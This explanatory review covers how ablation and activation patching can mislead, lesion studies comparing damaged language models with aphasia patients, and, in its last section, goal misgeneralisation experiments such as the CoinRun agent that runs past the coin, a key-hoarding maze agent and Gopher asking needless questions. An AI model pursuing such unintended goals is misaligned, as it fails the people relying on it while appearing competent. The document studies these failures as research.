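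Large language models also rescale the running total of their components' outputs to a standard size before choosing the next word. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that removing an attention head often shrinks this total, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Suppose the correct word has a score of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5. Removing the head leaves 9.5. If the rescaling then amplifies this by an extra 2%, the score becomes 9.69, a drop of only 0.31, so the head looks less important than it was. If the extra amplification is 6%, the score rises to 10.07, and removing a helpful head seems to improve the model.

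Rushing and Nanda checked this on one head in the small model Pythia-160M, using the 2% of words where the head contributed most. Zero ablation strengthened the rescaling on all of these words, while mean ablation did so on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. With another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct word's score even though the head had been helping.

### Self-repair

Rescaling is one cause of self-repair, in which the rest of a network partly compensates for the loss of a component. Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct contribution to the correct word's score with how much that score falls when the head is ablated. If the head contributed 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has supplied the other 0.3.

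*The Hydra Effect* measured how much a language model with 7 billion parameters can compensate for damage, using 1,209 prompts about facts such as which sport an athlete played. When the researchers ablated attention layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, which some researchers had suspected as the cause because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards it for having back-ups.

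The restored score sometimes came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. In other cases, later layers that normally reduce the leading answer's score reduced it by less. Rushing and Nanda give a simple example of the second case. If one component adds *x* to a word's score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, the two together add 0.3*x*. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3*x* instead of *x*, even though nothing has taken over the missing component's work.

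Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair generally works like this. They studied four language models judging whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each accounted for more than half of the model's ability to tell the difference. They then changed the output of these neurons in steps and measured how 81 later components responded. A back-up that switched on only after a failure would do nothing at first and then respond suddenly. A component that always opposed the main neurons would respond in proportion to each change. For example, it might contribute 1 − 3λ to the correct answer, where λ is the dose. Its contribution would be −2 when the main neurons worked normally (λ = 1), 1 at the halfway point (λ = 0) and 4 when their signal was reversed (λ = −1).

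Of the 81 components, 68 responded reliably in this proportional way, with 52 opposing the main neurons and 16 reinforcing them. Straight lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at two doses in between, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. So most of the apparent repair came from components following a rule they were already following.

This is good evidence for that task, but the same explanation may not apply to all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues picked components associated with words for truth and falsehood, and the lines held only within the natural range of the main neurons' output. Rushing and Nanda examined a million words of ordinary text and found that self-repair varied greatly from word to word and that different neurons compensated on different prompts. They thought a single explanation was unlikely.

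A component that the network uses can look unimportant when researchers ablate it alone, if other components compensate for its loss. Researchers can also overlook these back-ups, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows for GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. When the researchers ablated heads one at a time and ranked them by importance, a known back-up head ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, little better than chance. When they first removed the three main heads for the task and then ranked the remaining heads by how much their importance grew, the figure rose to 94%.

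Self-repair also occurs when a component is impaired but not removed, so it is not just an artefact of setting outputs to zero. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports it in a model whose weights the researchers stored with too little precision, which left the affected heads active but less accurate. In another experiment, the researchers ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, and the rest of the model restored 0.97 points of the lost score. Back-up components supplied 0.51 of those points, not counting the separately measured contribution of heads that normally suppress the leading answer.

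### Patches that act through a dormant pathway

Self-repair can hide a part that the network uses. Makelov and colleagues found that patching can also make a network seem to use something it doesn't. This can happen when researchers patch only one direction in a component's output (a particular combination of its numbers) because they suspect it represents a single feature.

A layer with just two numbers can show how this happens. The first number is 1 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −1 on the Colosseum prompt, but no later part of the model uses it. The second number is 0 on both prompts, but raising it would push the answer towards "Paris". The second number is therefore a dormant pathway, one that could affect the answer but normally doesn't.

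Now suppose that an experimenter patches the diagonal direction, along which both numbers rise together. A state's position on this diagonal depends on the sum of its two numbers, which is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum. To raise the sum from −1 to 1 along the diagonal, the patch adds 1 to each number:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the answer moves towards "Paris". This doesn't show that the diagonal represents the landmark's location, though the experimenter might conclude that it does. Only the first number differs between the prompts, and it doesn't affect the answer. The patch uses that difference to change the second number, which does affect the answer, and this doesn't happen in the unpatched model.

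Patching the whole layer exposes the mistake, because the state becomes (1, 0), the second number stays at 0, and the answer does not change. Researchers should be suspicious when patching part of a component has a large effect but patching all of it has none.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands a drink to somebody, the model correctly ends it with "Mary". Other researchers had already identified the attention heads mainly responsible for this behavior. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in another layer that seemed to represent the order of the names, although that layer contributed almost nothing to the task. For comparison, they also found a direction where the earlier analysis suggested this information should be, and further experiments confirmed that the model used it.

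Dormant pathways may also explain why researchers can sometimes change a model's answer about a fact by altering weights in a layer that doesn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway, so a successful edit does not reveal where the fact was stored.

These patches show that a direction can control the output, which may be all an engineer needs to know. But they don't show how the model produces its answer when nobody intervenes.

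### What changing one component at a time can miss

Even with realistic replacements and no dormant pathways, patching components separately may not reveal how they work together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) proves this for two heads, one of which feeds its output into the other.

Suppose that A normally outputs 1 and B outputs twice whatever A does, so B normally outputs 2. Writing *a* and *b* for the two outputs, we can compare two theories of the model's final score:

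- Theory 1: the score is *a* + *b*.
- Theory 2: the score is *a* + *b* + (*a* − 1)(*b* − 2*a*).

| Intervention | *a* | *b* | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Set A to 3 and let B respond | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Set B to 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Set A to 3 and B to 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Set A to 3 and hold B at 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 |

The theories agree in the first three rows, and would still agree if A alone or B alone were set to any other value. When only B changes, *a* − 1 is zero, and when only A changes and B responds normally, *b* − 2*a* is zero. The extra term is therefore zero in every experiment that patches one head at a time, and only the last two rows can reveal it.

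Kadu and colleagues calculate how much such experiments can miss when each connection is a straight-line relationship like the one between A and B. They consider all theories in which the score is a cubic polynomial, a sum of terms such as *a*, *ab* and *ab*<sup>2</sup> with at most three variables multiplied together in each. With two heads, a cubic has 10 coefficients. Patching one head at a time tests the cubic along two straight lines, and along each line it has four coefficients. Both lines pass through the network's normal state, so the data fix 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 independent quantities. The other three, 30% of the dimensions of this class of theories, remain undetermined. With five components, a cubic has 56 coefficients and the data fix 16, so the share missed rises to 71.4%.

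Connections in real networks are usually nonlinear, which helps when patching one component at a time. In 185 runs on three language models, this method always gave some evidence about every cubic theory, though the evidence was often weak. In 171 runs, the extra term that Kadu and colleagues predicted had a mean-square effect more than ten times as large when they patched both components together.

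Kadu and colleagues also tested directly whether such interactions matter in the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. In that circuit, some heads help later heads ignore the repeated name, "John", and the later heads copy the remaining name to the output. They checked whether a later head's effect on the answer stays the same after an earlier head changes. In our table, changing B from 2 to 5 raises the score by 3 when A is normal. After A changes to 3, the same change in B still raises the score by 3 under Theory 1 (from 5 to 8), but by 9 under Theory 2 (from −3 to 6).

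In the real circuit, the effect changed very little, by 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. A planned repetition on 24 new prompts also found changes within the limits the researchers had set in advance. This is reassuring for people who measure heads separately and add up the results.

These results are only partly reassuring. In a typical run, the largest change for any single pair of replacement values was 17.4% of the typical effect. The experimenters also set the later head's output themselves, so they did not test how the earlier head normally influences it. They could not tell whether the two heads interacted more than unrelated heads do, because most of the results for unrelated heads were too close to the computer's rounding error.

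### Controls that do the same amount of damage

An ablation can also do harm simply because it disturbs a fragile place in the network, whatever the ablated component was computing. A size-matched control tests for this by applying an equally large disturbance, unrelated to the component's computation, in the same place.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, used such controls on a family of image classifiers. Mean ablation changes the numbers in a block's output. For the control, they applied the same changes but shuffled which number received which change. If the ablation changed three numbers by 3, −1 and 0, for example, the control might change them by 0, 3 and −1. The total size of the change is the same, but it no longer corresponds to the information the block supplied.

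On 50,000 images, removing a single block from the smallest MambaVision model reduced accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points. The shuffled changes, which served as controls, reduced it by almost the same amount. Averaged over the blocks, the difference was between −0.044 and +0.016 points. In two other image classifiers, real ablations sometimes reduced accuracy much more than their controls did, by up to 4.2 points more in DeiT-Small and 1.0 in Swin-T, so the method can detect the loss of useful information.

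MambaVision's blocks may still do something useful. If removing a block causes a drop of only a third of a point, the difference from its control cannot be large. As a share of the total damage, the difference was about as large in the smallest MambaVision model as in Swin-T. Removing the six attention blocks one at a time caused drops totaling about 3 points, but removing them together lowered the score by 20.6. Shuffled changes to the same six blocks lowered it by only 7.8 points, even when Kousar and Zia shuffled each stage's blocks in the same way so that their effects could add up. The blocks evidently supplied important information, but each could be removed without much harm as long as the others remained.

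Shuffled controls can be unnatural too. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled change caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real ablation a drop of only 1.4, perhaps because shuffling put large changes where the network normally has small values. Kousar and Zia therefore repeated the MambaVision test with a control that kept each change in place but randomly reversed its sign, and got nearly the same result. They also averaged over ten shuffles, because differences seen with a single shuffle had sometimes disappeared later. Researchers who lesion language models to imitate aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury, could use the same controls.

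### What an ablation can establish

All these problems concern the step from a measured change to a claim about how the intact network works. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want papers to set out the assumptions behind that step. For activation patching, they list three:

- The components under study include every route that contributes to the behaviour.
- The patch does not activate a dormant route.
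- The measured score reflects the property that the claim is about.

They propose that researchers say whether they are making a causal claim, state what it assumes, test at least one assumption, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Two people then checked 30 papers and found no such section either, but they worked mainly from titles and abstracts, so this second result is weak evidence about the full papers.

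Researchers also need to specify which inputs and replacements a claim covers. In Asiaee's example, an experiment randomly swaps some of a network's internal values between two inputs. Swapping each value with a probability of 10% tests whether an explanation holds under mild changes, while a probability of 50% tests a much stronger claim. Once the claim is clear, researchers can calculate how many tests they need. For a score between 0 and 1, 738 randomly chosen tests are enough to estimate the average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, provided the number is fixed in advance. If researchers keep checking the results and stop when they like what they see, Asiaee's simplest method gives a margin of about 0.11 after the same number of tests.

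Ablation can provide sound evidence that a component is necessary under specific conditions. If replacing a head's output with realistic values reliably ruins an answer, and equally large random changes do not, then the model needs that head's information to give the answer under those conditions. Self-repair does not undermine this conclusion, because it usually reduces the measured damage.

The reverse inference, that a network doesn't use a feature if it still works without it, is much weaker. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that a network may use a feature and still work after that feature is ablated, because it has another route to the same result. They conclude that necessity is always relative to the interventions and contexts researchers have tested.

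Rushing and Nanda also defend ablation as a way to find the most important components, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. If one head contributes 5 points to a score and most others contribute 0.1, the first will still stand out after the network has made up for 70% of the effect of removing it. Self-repair is a greater problem for identifying borderline components and for measuring exactly how much each component contributes.

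### Controls for a disputed case

Suppose that two researchers disagree about whether a particular head normally helps a model to answer "Mary". One has found that ablating it lowers the score, and the other thinks that the result is an artefact. They could test the main alternative explanations as follows:

| Alternative explanation | Test | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Any disturbance in that place would do as much harm | Make shuffled changes of the same size | They do as much harm as the ablation |
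| The replacement put the model in an unnatural state | Use the head's output on closely matched prompts | The harm mostly disappears |
| The patch works through a dormant pathway | Patch the whole head, and record which later components respond | The effect disappears, or depends on components that are normally silent |
| The head's effect depends on what another head is doing | Change both heads, separately and together | The head's effect changes when the other head does |

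No single test would be enough. Values from matched prompts are more realistic than zeros, but they can still disturb the network more than average values would. Kousar and Zia estimate that replacing an output with one from a random image makes a change about 1.4 times as large as mean ablation does. Each kind of replacement therefore needs its own size-matched control.

The evidence would show that the head contributes to the original computation if performance fell sharply with matched replacements, fell much less with shuffled changes of the same size, and recovered when experimenters restored the head's normal output in a failing run. The recovery should also pass through later components that are active on ordinary prompts. If the effect stays about the same when other heads change, researchers can use its measured size to predict what happens elsewhere in the circuit.

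Ablating the head without harming performance would not prove the sceptic's claim that the head does not help, because a back-up might have compensated. The sceptic would also have to look for heads whose contribution grows after the ablation, remove those as well, and show that the original head still makes no difference. Even then, the test would rule out only the back-ups that had been found.

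A head that passes every test may still do the same work for many other tasks, as the transistors in the video game chip did. To find out whether its role is specific, researchers have to measure how the same damage affects those tasks too.

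## What has selective damage shown in language models?

Neuropsychologists test whether part of a brain has a specific role by comparing how the same injury affects several abilities. Researchers have recently applied this method to language models. The clearest results suggest that some models copy text by two partly separate routes. Claims that damaged models develop human language disorders have held up less well.

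### Two ways of copying text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Waxwing", for example, may be split into "w", "ax" and "wing". A model could copy a passage token by token, which would work even for gibberish, or it could pick up the meaning of each word and then write that word, which would work only for meaningful text. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, argue that models do both, using different attention heads. They compare this to the two routes in human reading, and to GR, the patient who read "canary" as "parrot".

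They found the heads by activation patching. Token heads raised the probability of the next token when a random sequence was repeating. Concept heads raised the probability of a token further on. If a head makes "ax" more likely before the model has even written "w", it is probably carrying the whole word. The researchers then replaced each group's outputs with averages and gave the model lists of ten words to copy or translate. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters:

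| | Copying nonsense | Copying English words | Translating words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token heads ablated | Fails | Intact | Intact |
| Concept heads ablated | Intact | Intact | Impaired |

Each damaged model does better than the other on one task, so the two cannot differ only in how much of a single resource they have left, unless having more of it can do harm. Each ablation also serves as a control for the other, because this pattern could not appear if any large disturbance ruined the model. The failure on nonsense is partly a result of how Feucht and colleagues chose the token heads, since they selected them for their effect on random tokens. But they did not use translation to choose the concept heads, so the failure on translation is a real discovery. The model can still copy English words after either ablation, as we would expect if either route can copy them.

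The two routes partly overlap. One of the strongest token heads also attended to the ends of words, as concept heads do. The contrast was weaker when every word was a single token, and in one of the four models, Pythia-6.9B, the effects of ablating token heads were less clear.

With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy. For instance, it changed "in many cases have caught myself" to "have caught myself many times". A similarly damaged Llama-3-8B rewrote a loop in a computer program as an equivalent single line.

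A double dissociation is not enough to show what each part does, so Feucht and colleagues also tested this directly. They recorded the concept heads' outputs while Llama-2-7B translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a prompt whose correct answer was a different word in Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had evidently carried the word's meaning without its language.

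### Claims that damaged models develop aphasia

People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and ungrammatically but understand speech fairly well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. *Bridging Brains and Models* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports imitating both disorders in OLMoE, a model with 16 layers. Each layer contains 64 small networks called experts, and the model uses eight of them for each token.

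Wang and colleagues damaged the experts one at a time, by overwriting their weights with random values, and ranked them by how much this affected scores on a test of grammar and a test of meaning. Damaging the top tenth for meaning cut the meaning score from 0.57 to 0.11. Damaging the top tenth for grammar cut accuracy on the grammar test from 75% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%. When asked how to make a sandwich, a model with grammar damage repeated the word "classic" five times. Wang and colleagues compare this to the repetitions of a patient with Broca's aphasia.

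These results do not amount to a double dissociation, because there is no score for the grammar lesion on the meaning test or for the meaning lesion on the grammar test. The single-expert results suggest much overlap. Of the 1,024 experts, 1,020 lowered the grammar score when damaged and 551 lowered the meaning score, so at least 547 did both. Many of these effects were tiny, but four experts were among the 15 most important for both tests. Wang and colleagues left these four out of the larger lesions to make the impairments more specific. Neuropsychologists who search for pure cases are also criticized for this kind of selection.

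*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, has better controls. They trained copies of a model on transcripts of patients' speech, identified the parts that contributed most to this training, and then damaged those parts. This lowered scores on a clinical test more systematically than random lesions of the same size did, so the choice of parts mattered. However, the study's main outcome combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming in one number, which measures the severity of an impairment but not its type.

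### Comparing damaged models and patients symptom by symptom

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, re-examined such claims by scoring models and people for the same symptoms. They used five models from three families, each with about 1 billion parameters. In each layer, they damaged either attention or the feed-forward network, which processes each word's information separately. They set between 25% and 100% of the weights in one component to zero, then gave the model 20 prompts from an aphasia test. Another AI model checked the answers for 21 symptoms, producing 112,426 scored answers.

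Feed-forward damage produced at least one symptom in 59.4% of answers and attention damage in 56.8%. The Euclidean distance between the two symptom profiles was 3.73 percentage points, or 8.05 when the damage removed a component completely.

The 3.73-point distance includes no sizable crossover, in which some symptoms would be more common after feed-forward damage and others after attention damage. The eight largest differences were all symptoms that were more common after feed-forward damage. The largest was unclear meaning, at 2.72 points, which accounts for more than half of the squared distance (7.4 out of 13.9). The remaining differences are so small that no symptom can have been more than about 0.7 points more common after attention damage. The same pattern might appear if feed-forward damage destroyed a little more of one shared resource and some symptoms were more sensitive to its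 loss than others.

Roll and colleagues therefore also compared lesions that had produced similar numbers of symptoms, and the distance was still 4.60 points. This is better evidence, because if two lesions produce the same total, more of one symptom must mean less of another. But this pattern rules out the loss of a single resource as the explanation only if losing more of that resource never makes a symptom rarer. Severe damage does make some symptoms rarer, since a model that writes only "the, the, the" can no longer make a false start or invent a word. Accuracy scores avoid this problem, which is one reason the copying experiment is easier to interpret.

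A further control compared pairs of lesions that had changed the model's next-word predictions and final internal state by similar amounts. The symptom profiles within a pair typically differed by 27 points. Some of that must be noise, since with 20 prompts a single changed answer moves a symptom's rate by 5 points. Still, attention and feed-forward damage differed in the same direction in all five models, and a second scorer gave similar results, so the scoring is unlikely to have created the difference. The evidence suggests that the two kinds of component do different work, but it reveals little about what that work is.

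The human comparison used 6,000 samples of speech, 5,000 from people with five types of aphasia and 1,000 from healthy people:

| Symptom | Human samples | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Wandering off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Symptoms also clustered differently in models and people. In a smaller set of texts that speech therapists had scored, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical syndrome, while none of the 255 model texts did. Roll and colleagues found some lesions whose effects resembled one type of aphasia more than another, but these similarities were small compared with the differences.

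The models' repetition loops partly reflect the method used to select each token. In the main experiment, Roll and colleagues always used the most likely next token, which encourages loops. The loops disappeared in a separate test that added randomness and a penalty for repetition. The selection method would not explain why the models so rarely had trouble finding words.

In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. The layer may still have a function, since other layers may have compensated for the damage. When the researchers damaged several layers at once, removing a quarter of the weights in one feed-forward component caused loops in 41% of answers, compared with 2% for one of the attention components. Larger models may therefore need larger lesions to produce symptoms, which would make it harder to assign a function to any one part.

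### Matching damaged models to individual patients

*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* instead compares damaged models with individual stroke patients. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used LLaVA 1.6, a model that can name pictures, and added random noise to one layer's weights at a time, in 4,000 combinations of layer, extent and strength. They sorted the answers into seven categories, such as correct answers, words with a related meaning and invented words. For 79.5% of 278 patients, at least one combination produced all seven categories in about the same proportions as the patient did.

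A search of 4,000 combinations should produce some good matches by chance, although the team's simulations suggest that lucky matches in each category separately would not be enough to explain the results. A larger problem is that the proportions can match even when the model and the patients get different pictures wrong. For example, patients usually name a ball and a rake correctly, but LLaVA often mistakes them for something else.

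Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, compared damage in a language model with stroke damage in people. They used patients' records to build a formula that predicts a stroke's location from the patient's errors, then applied it to the damaged model's errors. The predicted stroke was more like the strokes of the five patients whose errors best matched the model's than those of five random patients in 67% of picture-naming tests and 68% of sentence-completion tests, compared with 50% expected by chance.

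This is weak evidence about the model's organisation. The formula came from human patients, so it should produce a roughly human result for any plausible list of errors, even an invented one. For the same reason, it is no surprise that errors of meaning and errors of sound pointed to different brain regions, as they do in patients. The study also found that meaning errors were most common at moderate damage, while severe damage mostly left the model with no answer. An error type can therefore become more common and then less common as damage increases, which makes a crossover between error types hard to interpret.

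### A prediction from a missing part

*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) is a later, stronger test by the same team. Many psychologists think that people name a picture in two stages, first choosing a word by its meaning and then assembling its sounds. LLaVA chooses among tokens, which are fragments of spelling, and its designers gave it no stage for assembling sounds. If the theory is right, a damaged LLaVA should fail on the same pictures as patients when the patients' errors arise in choosing the word, but not when they arise in assembling its sounds.

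They compared about 37 million of LLaVA's attempts with those of 88 patients on 175 pictures. For each type of response, they calculated how well the pictures that prompted it in patients matched those that prompted it in the model. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pictures came in the same order, and 0 that the orders were unrelated. The example answers here are invented:

| Response to a picture of a cat | Prediction | Correlation |
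|---|---|---|
| Correct | Match | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word ("spoon") | Match | 0.44 |
| Similar meaning and sound ("rat") | Match | 0.41 |
| Similar meaning ("dog") | Match | 0.32 |
| No answer | None made | 0.42 |
| Invented word, similar sound ("cag") | None made | 0.35 |
| Real word, similar sound only ("mat") | No match | 0.11 |
| Invented word, different sound ("blorp") | No match | 0.08 |

All six firm predictions came true, and the two types left open also matched. The last two correlations did not differ significantly from zero. Patients made errors like "mat" more than twice as often as errors like "dog", so rarity does not explain the exceptions.

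A prediction like this, if confirmed, is stronger evidence than a label applied afterwards. Suppose a researcher compares a damaged model with 20 syndromes, each of which has an independent 5% chance of seeming to fit by luck. The chance of at least one match by luck alone is 64% (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). Even if a real resemblance would always produce a match, finding one multiplies the odds that the resemblance is real by only about 1.6 (1 ÷ 0.64). Under the same assumption, finding a match with a single syndrome named in advance multiplies the odds by 20 (1 ÷ 0.05).

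The researchers knew from LLaVA's design that it has no sound stage, so they did not have to infer this from the damage. They could also predict which errors should not match, so either an unexpected match or an unexpected mismatch would have counted against the theory.

When the team made this prediction, it already knew from its July paper that LLaVA rarely makes errors like "mat", as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, although that paper had not compared individual pictures. The boundary is also less sharp than the table suggests, because the margins of error for "dog" and "mat" overlap, and the correlation for errors like "mat" reached 0.27 when the researchers damaged only layer 19. LLaVA may have learned something about sound from spelling.

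The six matches may have a single cause, since a picture that is hard to name could produce several kinds of error in both people and models. Yang and colleagues suggest this explanation for invented words that sound similar. The result is therefore no evidence that LLaVA has separate parts. We can learn more from it about people, because if difficulty alone determined which pictures led to errors, patients' sound errors should have occurred on the same pictures too. To test the theory further, Yang and colleagues propose adding a component trained on speech and checking whether a match for errors like "mat" appears.

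### Grammar and practical uses of language

Some neuroscientists think the brain handles language in a network separate from those for reasoning and social understanding. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) looked for a similar division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. It used five tasks about the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five about its use, such as recalling a capital city or keeping track of which object is in which box.

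One study looked for the smallest set of connections that could do each task alone, called a circuit, rather than damaging one part and looking for a loss. To test a circuit, the researchers replaced the values on every other connection with values from a contrasting prompt, and required the model to keep at least 85% of its performance.

They then measured how much the circuits overlapped, dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, the overlap is 20 ÷ 180, or 0.11. A form task and a use task typically overlapped by this much, and two form tasks overlapped only slightly more, at 0.15. The models therefore had no single set of grammar connections that all the form tasks use.

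The results were different when Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks. A circuit for one form task typically recovered 11% of the performance on another, and a circuit for one use task recovered 14% on another. On tasks of the other kind, the figures were only 1% and 5%. Form tasks also grouped together when the researchers sorted tasks by which circuits could do them. The grouping was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or individual neurons.

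This is like a double dissociation, because each kind of circuit does better than the other on its own kind of task. It is evidence against one general mechanism that handles everything equally well. But a circuit that recovers 11% of the performance on another grammar task can hardly do that task, so the evidence suggests many partly separate mechanisms, some more alike than others, rather than two modules. Every circuit also included all of the model's feed-forward layers, so a large enough lesion there could harm both grammar and practical tasks.

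### Separable parts that depend on each other

Even a clean separation would not show that one ability is independent of the other. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, make this objection to the argument that language and thought use different brain networks, so thought is independent of language. Adults who lose language after a stroke can usually still work out what other people are thinking, but deaf children who grow up without a sign language have trouble doing so. Language may help people acquire this ability, even if they can later use it without language.

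Lupyan and colleagues apply the same argument to language models. A model may have one circuit for making verbs agree and others for diagnosing patients, but this would not show that its diagnoses are independent of language, because it learned medicine from text. Many models also do better on tasks like diagnosis when they write out their reasoning first.

The copying heads may be another example. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the strongest concept heads had behaved like token heads earlier in training, so concept copying may have developed partly from token copying, though Feucht and colleagues saw this less clearly in Pythia. Ablating a trained model can show what it needs now, but finding out what it needed in order to learn would require changing its training. Lupyan and colleagues suggest comparing models trained on language with models trained only on other data. They predict that the models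 trained without language would struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds.

### Why these results say little about goals

Most of the failures in these studies were losses of skill. A model that can write only "the, the, the" might have had almost any goal before the damage. The tasks also didn't include situations where different goals would lead to different behavior. A model that aimed to help its user and one that aimed only to predict the next word would both translate "child" correctly, and both would fail if they lost the heads that carry the word's meaning.

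The paraphrasing model comes closest to a competent failure, since it wrote fluent sentences with nearly the right meaning. Its paraphrases don't show whether its goal was to preserve meaning or to copy exactly, because they are about equally likely under both goals. A model that aimed to copy exactly would also paraphrase if it had lost the means to do so but could still reproduce meaning. To tell the two goals apart, an experimenter would have to leave both abilities intact and find a situation in which the goals would lead to different words.

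## Does skilled behaviour in a new setting identify a goal?

Situations in which two goals would lead to different behaviour are easiest to build in video games and simulated mazes, where researchers can move objects without affecting the agent's skills. The first such experiments showed that an agent can competently pursue something its designers never rewarded, but it has been harder to establish what the agent is pursuing.

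### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play from the screen image alone, using 100,000 computer-generated levels. The network earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

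The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, a case of goal misgeneralisation.

The agent did collect some coins, perhaps only because they lay in its path. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often it would have hit a coin it couldn't see. The agent actually hit the coin more often than that, so it may have been slightly drawn to the coin. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

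When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the resulting agents went for it far more reliably, and randomizing a larger share of levels helped more. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each level, and their agents learned to collect coins anywhere. Networks of this kind can evidently learn to seek the coin, but the original levels did not reward seeking it over going to the end of the level.

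### Keys, a bad guide and needless questions

Another of Langosco and colleagues' agents collected keys in a maze and used them to open chests. It earned reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already had.

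Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This fits its behaviour, but they chose the description after watching the agent, and "sometimes visiting chests" is loose enough to fit many other agents too.

The researchers had designed the environments to produce both of these failures. Shah and colleagues found another such failure in an agent that a different team had built for a different purpose, the one that followed its partner around coloured spheres in the wrong order. It did far worse by following this partner than it would have by moving at random. It received its running reward as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake.

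"Follow the partner" could mean staying close to the partner or copying the order in which the partner visited the spheres. During training, the partner sometimes vanished partway through and the agent carried on in the order it had seen, which it could not have done by only staying close.

Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as *x* + *y* − 3 by first requesting the values of the unknowns. Every sample had two unknowns. Gopher also produced the right number of questions for expressions with one or three, so it had not simply learned to produce two. But when given 6 + 2 to evaluate, it responded "What's 6?" and gave the total, 8, only after receiving an answer.

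The researchers interpret this as a goal of asking the user at least one question before answering, but pattern continuation explains it equally well. In all ten samples, a question came straight after the expression, so a model that merely continued the pattern would also have asked one.

### Levels that separate the possible goals

At least four goals fit the CoinRun agent's behaviour in training: reaching the coin, reaching the right-hand end, reaching a tall wall, and running right while jumping over obstacles. The last is a learned movement rather than a destination. A fixed sequence of button presses does not fit, because the agent succeeded in levels with different obstacles.

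The following invented levels would separate the four. The table gives the place where an agent with each goal should end up:

| Level | Coin | Right-hand end | Tall wall | Keep running right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training level | End | End | End | End |
| 1. Coin on a ledge halfway | Ledge | End | End | End |
| 2. Coin on a ledge near the start, and halfway along a tall wall that the agent can walk through | Ledge | End | Halfway wall | End |
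| 3. Coin on a ledge near the start, and a chasm ahead that the agent can only bypass by first going back to the left | Ledge | End | End | Chasm |

Moving the coin, as in level 1, rules out only the coin as the goal. Levels 2 and 3 together separate all four goals, because no two columns have the same pair of entries.

Langosco and colleagues ran a test like level 2, in which the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. An agent that stopped at the wall even 3% of the time would have had only about a 3% chance of passing through all 114 times, so the wall was not its destination. The test could not distinguish running right from heading for the right-hand end, because open ground beyond the wall moves the end further away.

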